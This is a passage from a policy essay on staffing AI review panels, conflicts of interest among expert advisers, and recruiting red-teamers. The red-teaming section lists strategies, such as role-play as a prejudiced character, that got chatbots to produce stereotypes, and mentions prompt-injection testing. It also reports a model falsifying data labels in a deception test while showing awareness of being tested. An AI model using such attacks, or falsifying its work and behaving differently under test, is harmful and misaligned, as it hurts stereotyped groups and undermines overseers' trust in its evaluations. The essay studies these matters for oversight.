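Schwarcz later studied state programmes of this kind in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014). Some states have a proxy advocate, a government office that argues for consumers. Stein describes it as appearing before an agency in place of consumers who can't take part themselves and backing their point of view with evidence. Other programmes give independent consumer groups a formal role. *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) reports that Schwarcz found considerable potential in several programmes and thought that combining the two most successful forms could work especially well. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter) lists conditions that Schwarcz identified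 for success, including a shared purpose among the representatives and organisations with both legitimacy and expertise. Schwarcz was a former representative who knew the work first-hand but was not a neutral observer.

An AI review body could combine the two forms by employing one or two people to work for its outside members. The staff would have time to read a 400-page test report, and the members would know which parts of it matter to a claimant.

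### A selection procedure

The first step is to find out who bears the harm, and a list of users is the wrong place to start. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. Gilman recounts that the tenants worried about errors in recognizing women and people of color, and about the landlord using the data for evictions. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. The landlord was the customer, so a customer survey would have missed the tenants' concerns. For the housing benefit model, the city should consider current claimants and also people who abandoned the form, children in the household and landlords waiting for rent.

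The list will be longer than the number of seats, so the city has to rank the groups. Severity matters, but so does how little the other members already know. For a single fault, a rough value for adding a member is

H × m × p

where H is the expected harm if nobody notices the fault, m is the probability that the rest of the panel misses it, and p is the probability that the new member spots it. With several faults, one adds up the values. In this invented example, the panel already has engineers and a welfare lawyer, and p is 0.5 throughout.

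| Group | Harm (H) | Chance the panel misses it (m) | Value of a seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carers with irregular payments | 8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| People who gave up on the online form | 7 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| People who read English as a second language | 6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| People facing eviction | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

People facing eviction suffer the worst harm but rank last, because the lawyer already sees them every week. The city should recalculate after each appointment. If the carer it appoints also reads English as a second language and has the same 0.5 chance of spotting the fault affecting that group, the value of the third row falls to about 1.05. The formula measures only help in finding faults, so people facing eviction may still have a strong claim to be heard when the city decides what risk of a wrongful refusal is acceptable.

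Nominations should then be open to individuals as well as organisations. A notice on a website will mostly reach people who already read such notices. Gilman recommends a deliberate plan to find community groups and reach people through several channels. For the city, this could mean leaflets at food banks and a phone number for people who don't want to fill in a form. NAIC recently added a useful scholarship that lets a person attend one meeting without committing to two years. A trial meeting also lets the panel see whether a quiet applicant is observant.

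A company under review should have no part in choosing who speaks for affected groups. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter from more than 40 organisations including Oxfam and Transparency International, calls for open selection "without industry involvement in selecting non-industry representatives". The letter is mainly about climate and other corporate standards, and some of its signatories might hope to fill such seats. The reasoning still applies to AI, because a developer that can choose among ten critics can pick the mildest and truthfully say that it appointed a critic. By this principle, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic should not choose the public's representatives on the Standards Authority they are planning.

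Neither the vendor nor the department buying the housing benefit model should choose who speaks for the affected groups. The city's ombudsman could run a small nominating committee instead. The vendor could tell the committee relevant facts, such as that a candidate works for a competitor, but it would have no veto.

Terms and pay should be fixed before anyone applies. A single term of about three years gives a member time to learn the work and removes the need to please whoever handles renewals. NAIC's representatives have to submit a recertification form halfway through their two-year terms, which gives the board an early chance to drop someone. Pay should cover reading time as well as meetings. The city should also check whether the fee would reduce a member's benefits, so that the panel doesn't lose a carer because the fee counted as undeclared income.

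Pay also has to arrive on time. In 1988, California voters created a system that compensates consumer groups for challenging insurers' rate increases. According to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026), the insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, relayed complaints that a few regular participants dominate it. Consumer Watchdog, whose compensation last year included money for work dating back to 2021, replied that difficulty getting paid is a main barrier to taking part. Both may be right, since only groups with large reserves can wait years for their money. Lara has since changed the rules, and consumer groups say in *The Next California Insurance Commissioner Must Fully Restore The Consumer Intervenor Program* (2026) that the changes will make it even harder to take part and fund the work.

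### Objections to these seats

Critics of advocates often say that nobody chose them. A columnist in PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010) called this the biggest complaint about consumer advocates, and asked who sets their agenda and whom they answer to. These are fair questions, but how much they matter depends on what the advocate is claiming. If an advocate says that an appeal letter gives the wrong address, the panel can check the address, and it doesn't matter who chose the advocate. If the advocate says that tenants would accept slower decisions in exchange for fewer errors, the panel should ask how the advocate knows. A survey of 500 tenants from last month is better evidence than the strong opinion of an organisation's director.

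The appointing committee can ask for some of this in advance. NAIC asks organisations for their by-laws, if available, and does not count a group with significant insurance industry funding as a consumer organisation. A funding rule can't show that an organisation listens to the people it speaks for, so the committee should also ask each organisation when it last changed its position because of them. Pairing an advocate with a person from the affected group also helps, because each can notice when the other is generalising too far.

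Affected groups also disagree among themselves. A claimant with a simple case and rent due on Friday may want the model switched on tomorrow, while a carer with an unusual income may want a human to read every file. Both are reasonable, and a panel that hears only one of them will mistake that view for the whole group's. The need to hear both conflicts with Schwarcz's finding that consumer representatives do better when they share a purpose. A united group is harder to ignore, but if its members settle their differences in private, the panel loses information it needs. The representatives could agree on the facts and on any faults they all want fixed, and openly report their disagreements about trade-offs. When a trade-off is important enough, the body can pay for a survey of the whole group.

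Lay members sometimes can't follow the evidence. Most people would struggle to judge whether a model's failure on a simulated network means that real networks are safe, and a short briefing won't change that. But the engineers probably can't follow housing benefit law either, and nobody suggests removing them. Gilman cites research from environmental programmes in which giving affected people their own technical advisers led to better decisions and more public confidence. The adviser should work for the lay members, because a developer's engineer who explains the developer's test is also defending it. The representatives in NAIC's programme handle difficult material well, but many of them are attorneys and policy analysts, so the programme is only limited evidence that a newly appointed claimant could do the same.

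The most damaging criticism of participation is that it is only for show. Gilman warns that officials can use it as "window dressing" for policies they have already chosen, and that people at public hearings often feel "talked at" with no real chance to affect the outcome. A panel that exists for show may be worse than none, because it takes time from people who have little to spare and lets the developer answer later complaints by saying that it consulted the community.

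Gilman recommends bringing people in before decision-makers have committed themselves and saying which decisions are still open. Before accepting a seat, a candidate can test this by asking what the panel could change this month. If the contract is signed and the launch date is public, the panel may be able to change only the wording of the letters. Under the principles for corporate standards bodies, a body should also be able to show afterwards how it dealt with each piece of input, including why it rejected some of it. A year of replies that are all just "noted" is fairly strong evidence that nobody took the objections seriously, although replying to every objection doesn't prove that anyone did.

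There is some evidence that public participation can improve decisions. Gilman quotes a National Academies review of environmental decisions, which found that participation is associated with better results on average. As with Amsterdam, agencies that consult people may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain the better results.

### When almost everyone is affected

The procedure works for the housing benefit model because the city can say roughly who will bear the harm. A frontier model has no similarly identifiable group of affected people. The same release may help a student with an essay, encourage a lonely person to talk to it all night, and help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The hospital's patients may never have used the model. No panel of ten can include everyone affected, and a member who claims to speak for "users" or "humanity" has no way to find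 out what those people think.

It is more practical to start with what is new in each release. If a model is much better at hacking than the last one, the body needs people who run hospital computer networks, and perhaps a patient whose operation was delayed by a cyberattack. If the main change is that the model holds longer and warmer conversations, the body needs parents, people who have become dependent on a chatbot and staff from a crisis line. This requires a roster of people who have agreed to serve when their subject comes up, and a small permanent group to decide whom to call. NAIC's list already resembles a roster, since it includes specialists in cystic fibrosis, disability rights and car repair and doesn't expect one "consumer" to know about all of them. Its shortage of property specialists shows that someone has to recruit people to fill the gaps.

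The permanent group will overlook some affected people when it chooses whom to call. It could reserve some places on each review for people who nominate themselves after the developer announces what the model can do. The developer would have to make this announcement before release, which it may resist for commercial reasons.

The people on a roster can help find faults, but they can't decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The insurance industry makes the same objection to consumer advocates. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they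 slow AI development. The poll shows that people want standards, but it doesn't show what those standards should be, because respondents didn't have to say which useful features they would give up.

Selection by lot suits trade-offs better than fault-finding. A few hundred randomly chosen people could spend several days on one trade-off, such as whether a model should refuse some legitimate security research in order to stop more attacks, and hear from both researchers and victims. The draw would still often miss small groups, since 300 people have only a 26% chance of including someone from a group that makes up one person in a thousand. A draw in one country would also leave out most of the people a worldwide release affects. Developers can't organise a draw in every country before each release, but they could bring together randomly chosen people in several countries once a year to discuss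 recurring trade-offs, and give the results to the panels that review individual models.

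## Limiting conflicts of interest and capture

Even carefully selected members of a review body may come to see things the developer's way, including when the developer had no part in choosing them. Money, a shared professional outlook, or dependence on the developer for information can cause this capture, even if no one lies.

### How each route changes the list of faults

Financial ties to a vendor tend to keep the faults that are most expensive for the vendor out of the report. Suppose a member of the housing benefit panel earns consulting fees from the vendor. This member will probably still report a wrong phone number in the appeal letter, because the vendor can fix it in a minute, but will be tempted to play down a fault that could cost the vendor the contract, such as the model's treatment of carers' income.

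A shared outlook can bias a review body even when no member has been paid. If all the members have spent their careers building language models, they may see that a system wrongly refuses 3% of claims, consider that a good result, and not list the errors as a fault. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, written for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls a related problem "intellectual bias" and distinguishes it from financial conflict.

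Members who depend on the vendor for information may miss problems even if they are honest and open-minded. For example, if the vendor supplies the test cases and few involve carers, the panel can study every case and report that the model handles income well, yet miss errors that affect carers.

Adding members to a review body helps protect against conflicts of interest that affect only some of them, because the others can still report faults, but it doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five members each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fault, so that the chance of at least one reporting it is 97%. If two of them take the vendor's money and keep quiet about half of what they find, that chance falls only to 93%. If instead there is a 40% chance that their common training makes all five regard the fault as normal, it falls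 to 58%. If instead there is a 70% chance that the vendor's material doesn't show the fault at all, it falls to 29%.

Most of the research is nevertheless about money, presumably because money is easier to count.

### Who sits on the FDA's committees

The best-measured case is the FDA, which decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the United States. It has more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the two that review opioids. Each has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers, and may have a non-voting industry representative. The FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs particular expertise. In April 2025, the agency announced that it would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

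Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for people with the condition under discussion and their carers. Public interest groups have complained to the agency that many consumer seats are vacant or go to people with ties to academia, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*.

The committees only advise, but 88% of the FDA's actions from 2010 to 2021 agreed with their votes, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). Some of that agreement would have occurred without the committees' influence, since the agency looked at the same evidence.

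A typical FDA advisory committee meeting lasts about eight hours. According to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, the company presents its evidence for about two hours, and the FDA's own scientists then give their view of it for another hour or two. An AI review panel that hears only from the developer gets no second opinion on the evidence.

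### How members with financial ties voted

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members recused themselves only 22 times.

Lurie and colleagues studied the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular product. They left out unanimous votes and compared members with and without conflicts at the same meeting. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely as the others to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Oddly, the difference came from members with ties to competitors, for whom the ratio was 1.20. For members with ties to the drug's own maker, the ratio was 0.74, but only 11 meetings were usable and the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so that estimate is too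 imprecise to be of much use.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) draws on far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the company with the odds for a member without ties. The last column converts them into percentages, assuming that 60% of members without ties vote for the company.

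| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Share voting yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to the company whose drug is under review | 1.49 | 69% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Advisory board seat, for that company only | 4.97 | 88% |

The middle figure could easily be due to chance. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) adds that members who had received honoraria from both the company and its competitors were less likely to favour the company than members with no ties.

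Exclusive ties might matter more for several reasons. Someone paid by only one company gains when that company does, while someone who also works for its rivals may lose as much as they gain from an approval. A consultant with six clients can also risk annoying one of them. Or the opinion may come before the money, since a company would naturally invite experts who already like its drug onto its advisory board. Voting records can't distinguish between these explanations.

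The two results also may not really differ, even though only one is statistically significant. If the two estimates are independent, the published p-values imply that a gap this large would appear by chance more than one time in three. The advisory board result is much stronger evidence that a close, exclusive relationship matters.

To explain their finding about competitors, Lurie and colleagues also suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of general sympathy with the industry. If so, part of the apparent effect of money is really a shared outlook, which selling the shares wouldn't remove. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found the evidence on members' votes mixed.

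### Why removing these members rarely changed the result

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, and it stayed the same at 4. The outcome didn't change at any of them.

This is unsurprising because nearly half of the 76 votes were unanimous. When a committee votes 9 to 4 in favor, removing the members with conflicts eliminates the majority only if they cast at least five more yes votes than no votes. The average bias was also small. If 60% of members without conflicts vote yes, a ratio of 1.10 means that 66% of members with conflicts do, so three such members together add one yes vote every five or six meetings.

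But conflicted members can change the outcome of a close vote when there are many of them. In 2005 a committee considered whether three painkillers, the COX-2 inhibitors, should stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for keeping the drugs on the market, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. The meeting fell outside the years that Lurie and colleagues studied.

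A recount also misses any influence conflicted members had on their colleagues' votes. And it is less reassuring for a body whose job is to find faults. In a vote, the majority can outvote one biased member, but if the housing benefit panel's only security specialist keeps quiet about a flaw, the other members can't raise it themselves because they never saw it.

### Money that reaches advocates

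Patient and consumer representatives seldom own drug shares, but many belong to organisations that take money from drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) traced the affiliations of the representatives at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, and the donors to those organisations. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug company funding. At 11%, the funding came from the company whose drug was under review. Many of these ties were not mentioned at the meetings.

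The study didn't test whether the ties changed anyone's vote. The evidence on public speakers, who testify but don't vote, is stronger. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts. The money may not have changed their minds, since a company can pay the travel costs of patients who did well on its drug. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases of a sponsor flying a speaker to a meeting. Even if every speaker is sincere, the committee still hears disproportionately from patients the drug helped.

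An AI developer could similarly fund a charity whose blind members find the developer's model useful. The charity would be right about the benefits, but might hesitate to mention a privacy problem if doing so would end the grant. American insurance regulators refuse to count industry-funded groups as consumer organisations, which is a sensible precaution, though it can exclude small groups with no other funding.

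### The FDA committee on AI therapists

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health conditions. FDA's *Panel Roster* (2025) lists 11 panel members. Going by the roster and their introductions, they were:

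- three psychiatrists and a psychologist;
- two cardiologists (one of them in the chair), a neurologist and an endocrinologist;
- a computer scientist;
- an executive of a nonprofit that works on mental health and addiction;
- the consumer representative, Melissa Clarkson, who teaches biomedical informatics.

The psychiatrists and the nonprofit executive were temporary members. Clarkson had become a patient advocate after a medical problem affected her family, but nobody on the panel introduced themselves as having been treated for depression or used a therapy chatbot. FDA's *Panel Roster* (2024) lists an industry representative from the device maker Medtronic, but the committee had no industry representative in 2025. Under FDA's *Charter of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, neither consumer nor industry representatives vote.

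The FDA asked the panel about a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with major depression. Members thought it could reach people who have no therapist, but FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also records concerns about missed signs of self-harm, invented advice, changes in the model after approval, privacy, dependence and commercial incentives. Members wanted trials that compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and count how often it misses a safety problem. They were more worried about selling it without a prescription, and even more about letting it diagnose people by itself. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that the chair said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," when the questions turned to children.

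Some of these points reflect who attended the meeting. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, wanted regular reports from the device because he would feel responsible for a treatment he had prescribed. Clarkson observed that several people had mentioned accountability without discussing it, and asked who would be responsible when a device caused harm. According to the transcript in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the first answers came from two guest speakers, the developer of a therapy chatbot and the chief medical officer of Verily, a company in Google's parent group. The FDA asks guest speakers to disclose their interests but doesn't formally screen them. The chatbot's developer said developers should be responsible for direct harm, so speakers don't always answer in their own interest.

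Six of the 16 public presentations came from people at companies in the field. A psychologist from Slingshot AI argued that wellness apps like the company's own were low risk and should not face overly prescriptive rules. The chief executive of Gray Sky AI wanted a licensed clinician behind every such product, which is how Gray Sky's app already works.

The FDA issued no conflict waivers for the meeting, but the panel was discussing a type of device rather than a particular company's product, so it had no applicant to please or disappoint. The panel's caution is encouraging, but the same people might treat a real application differently.

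### The EU expert group's missing red lines

In 2018 and 2019, a group of 52 experts wrote ethics guidelines on AI for the European Commission. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, wanted it to name "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry had strongly dominated the guidelines.

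AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* gives a similar account from another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. According to Pachl, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, made sure the term "red lines" was removed. A section on long-term risks also disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised the result as a breakthrough by a very diverse group.

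Metzinger and Pachl lost the argument, so their account may be one-sided, although nobody disputes that the red lines were removed. It's also debatable whether this counts as capture. Bonefeld-Dahl openly represented an industry association and acted accordingly. The group's work looks more like a negotiation in which one side was stronger, which is a problem if the public thinks it's reading independent expert advice. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, which made this harder to judge. The same article notes that Access Now also received money from technology companies, but this digital rights group pushed for red lines from inside, so the funding evidently didn't secure its agreement.

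Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* still called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The loss was also partly temporary, because the EU AI Act later banned some uses of AI.

### The American balance rule and its limits

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in their members' viewpoints and in relation to their work, according to Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*. The Act also requires agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by special interests and by whoever appoints the members. It doesn't apply to a company's own review panel, but a company could easily adopt the same rules.

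Appointments became an important issue in June 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the national vaccine committee after complaining that most had received substantial drug company funding. But PharmaVoice reports that the committee's conflict rate had fallen from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. In March 2026 a federal judge put the new appointments on hold. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood* (2026), the court found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the remade committee wasn't fairly balanced. California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel* quotes the judge's finding that only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines.

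The ruling was preliminary, but the case shows that an official can capture a body by using a conflict-of-interest complaint to dismiss all its members, without having to influence any of them.

"Fairly balanced" is also vague about which points of view count and how many seats each should have. The city could make the standard testable for the housing benefit panel by requiring at least one member without industry ties for every row in its table of failures.

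### Do the best experts all have ties?

Companies often reply that strict rules exclude the people who know most, and there is some evidence for this. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found only a weak link between financial conflicts, as the FDA defined them, and votes for drug approval. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than financial conflicts did. They also found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval rose. If experts are harder to convince, excluding them may have helped drug companies, though other things, such as the quality of the drugs, may also have changed over the same years.

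But committees can often find experts without ties if they look. Conflict rates on the 16 drug committees that Lurie and colleagues studied ranged from 10% to 51%, and seven had rates of 20% or less. The vaccine committee's long decline in conflicts suggests the same.

Frontier AI is probably one of the harder fields in which to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger said that companies were hiring computer science doctoral students before they had finished, and that universities would have to pay at least four times a professor's salary to get them back. He said philosophers were also getting friendly offers from Google and Huawei. A researcher with a salary and shares from one AI company has an exclusive financial tie, the kind that looked worst in Pham-Kanter's data. The tie is also much larger than those most FDA advisers had.

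A review body can consult experts who have conflicts of interest without giving them a seat. Their knowledge is most valuable for finding and explaining faults, so they can give evidence and answer questions. They can then leave before the body judges how serious the faults are and decides what to do, when their interests are most dangerous. The body still needs at least one independent member who knows enough to notice an evasive answer.

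### Rules for members' interests

The studies didn't test particular thresholds or waiting periods, so the numbers in these rules are judgement calls.

Before each review, members should disclose pay, shares, research funding and any job they are discussing with a developer, along with the main donors of any organisation they help to run. They should give amounts. About 2% of the FDA's form covers outside involvements, and the form doesn't mention organisational ties explicitly, which may be one reason so many went unreported. Witnesses and public speakers should disclose the same things. The body should publish the disclosures 15 days before it meets, the deadline American law sets for the FDA's conflict waivers.

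A review body should also publish how it decides which members must stand aside. The FDA withdrew its ten-step guidance on this in 2019, and GAO found in March 2026 that the agency still hadn't replaced it. Disclosure alone isn't enough, because the other members can't know how far to discount what a conflicted colleague tells them.

| Tie | What the person may do |
| --- | --- |
| Pay, shares, an advisory role or a possible job with the developer under review | Give evidence, then leave |
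| Small ties to several developers, including this one | Join the discussion but not the decision |
| Ties only to competitors | Take part, unless the outcome would clearly affect the competitor |
| A leading role in an organisation that gets more than 5% of its income from the developer | Give evidence, then leave |

Recusal can leave a review body without expertise it needs. No cardiologist was present when an FDA committee considered whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. A body should therefore choose a deputy in advance for each rare skill, and the deputy's ties should differ from the main member's.

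A two-year cooling-off period before joining seems reasonable for people who have worked for a developer the body reviews. Former employees who keep shares in the company still have a financial interest in it, so they should sell the shares or stand aside for as long as they hold them. Barring members from working for those developers for a year after they leave the body makes it less tempting to use a review to win a job. The body may have to pay people for that year, or it will attract mainly those who can afford to wait.

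Developers should have no say over the technical seats either, including any on the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Letting one official make all the appointments is also risky. Members of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee serve at the commissioner's discretion, so a commissioner who dislikes their advice can replace them. It is safer to have two or three separate institutions each appoint some of the members to fixed, staggered terms, and to allow dismissal only for reasons the body has published in advance.

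## Recruiting red-teamers compared with appointing committee members

Red-teamers usually work with the running system, while many committee members see only documents and presentations. A benefit recipient who wants to find faults might therefore achieve more on a red team than on a committee. That depends on whom companies recruit, what they tell testers to look for, and which discoveries they count.

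### Where companies find red-teamers

A company's own staff can test a model long before outsiders may see it. Specialists test models under contract, and government institutes such as AISI test them by agreement with developers. Companies also hire crowds from online job platforms and pay them by the task or the hour. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine fault. At public events, such as the DEF CON hacking conference, visitors take turns attacking models.

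Bounties and crowd platforms attract different people. A bounty normally pays only for the kinds of fault the company has listed in advance, so a claimant who notices a confusing appeal letter has little reason to report it there. A crowd platform reaches more ordinary users, but only those who already look for work on it.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds, or other language models. Crowds had limited time and tended to pick risks where an attack worked quickly, so harder risks could go untested. Experts had more time and sometimes had access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Organisers usually published what they paid crowds but not what they paid experts.

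A benefit recipient who joined through a crowd platform would probably have had less time and weaker access than a security specialist, so if the recipient found less, that would be poor evidence that recipients make bad testers. The review ends with questions for organisers, including why they chose these members, how many come from outside, and what blind spots the team may have.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The robustness and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) name three outside testers.

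| Outside tester | Risk | Result for Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan, a security company | Instructions hidden in web pages or files that take control of the model | Estimated 8.5% attack success within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AISI | Attacks on outsiders' software during a simulated security exercise | 60 of 499 runs, but 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly |
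| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Deception and sabotage | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task |

All three are technical organisations, and none took part as an affected group. That is reasonable for these risks, since someone who had merely used the model would be unlikely to find them. But OpenAI also tested for emotional reliance and self-harm, and for those tests it reports conversations with simulated users. Simulations are easy to repeat thousands of times, but they may miss what a person who has been through a crisis would notice, such as a kind phrase that makes it harder to end the conversation and call a friend.

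Specialists also face time limits. Apollo had three days with Astra, with high-volume access to the model's visible reasoning on two of them. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of the samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

### Whom testers consult

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, in companies, universities and government projects. Few used research on users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform.

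One interviewee's company recruited aggressive users because they would make good attackers, and put them on the red team alongside the professionals. This can be a sensible way to find out how people will abuse a system, but it selects for almost the opposite of what a review needs from someone the system might hurt.

Other testers had little freedom to use their own knowledge. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a share of a keyword list and discussed only those words. A carer on either team might never have had a reason to mention how carers get paid.

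Professional experts didn't always make up for the absence of users. A company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, who knew about patients but not about how patients behave with a chatbot. They supplied standard questionnaires that were sound in a clinic, but people were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

Testing also tended to come late. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it beginning just before release. By then, acting on a serious finding is expensive, and managers may not want to hear it. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defending team win. In a government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

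Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of attacks on language models. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming, although a few had done so in other research. Nineteen tested only single questions and answers, which would miss a harm that develops over a long conversation.

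Ten of the 22 had reused existing datasets, and usually adopted someone else's definition of harm as a result. Even people who built their own datasets could narrow the definition unintentionally. One team making a dataset about social stigmas gathered suggestions from people and from research, but the technical team chose which to include, keeping only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

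Fifteen of these interviewees were doctoral students, so the study is mainly about academic research. Both sets of interviews show ways a diverse red team can end up doing the same work as a uniform one, but neither can show how common a practice is at frontier developers.

### The Korean study

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited testers for their lived experience in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. *Jibangdae* is a derogatory South Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area, and people who attended one are often assumed to be less able. Twenty students and graduates of these universities tried to make chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about their group.

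The researchers advertised on two online communities, one for professionals and one for university students, and warned that the work might involve offensive material. They received 117 expressions of interest. They then surveyed applicants about their own bad experiences with the stereotype and checked for signs of trauma. They excluded seven applicants who reported symptoms of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep, and gave them information about counselling.

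Each of the 20 participants was paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and would have received the full amount even after stopping early. After 20 minutes of training, they had 45 minutes to attack a model of their choice. They could use templates whose examples came from unrelated subjects. They then took a break with a breathing exercise and were interviewed.

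The participants made 82 attacks and rated 52 of them (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many attacks combined strategies, so the rows below add up to more than 82.

| Strategy | Attacks | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have the model play a prejudiced character | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| State a prejudice as fact and invite agreement | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| Ask for an "objective" account of what people think | 16 | 7 | 44% |
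| Set up a scene in which someone discriminates | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Urge the model to be harsher | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Give an innocent reason for the request | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The perfect scores come from very few attempts. A strategy that works 60% of the time would succeed six times out of six in about one case in 20. Urging the model to be harsher also has an advantage over the other strategies, because people would mostly try it after the model had begun to cooperate.

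The records show that participants drew on their own knowledge. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and had the model play such a parent gossiping on the phone after interviewing a tutor. The model added, without prompting, that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Participants also objected to answers that described discrimination accurately but treated it as a fact of life for the individual to overcome. A keyword list would probably have missed those answers.

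The Korean study had no comparison group of outsiders, so a resourceful graduate of a Seoul university might have done as well with the same templates. Participants also judged their own attacks. Weidinger and colleagues compared attackers from inside and outside the targeted group and found no significant difference in how often they succeeded. The Korean results are good evidence that people can turn lived experience into test cases after 20 minutes of training, but they don't show that these people do it better than outsiders.

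### What the work costs testers

Kim and colleagues gave participants standard psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. Distress rose with an effect size of 1.08 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes). Negative emotions rose by almost as much (1.00). Participants became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47, only just statistically significant). Their personal self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

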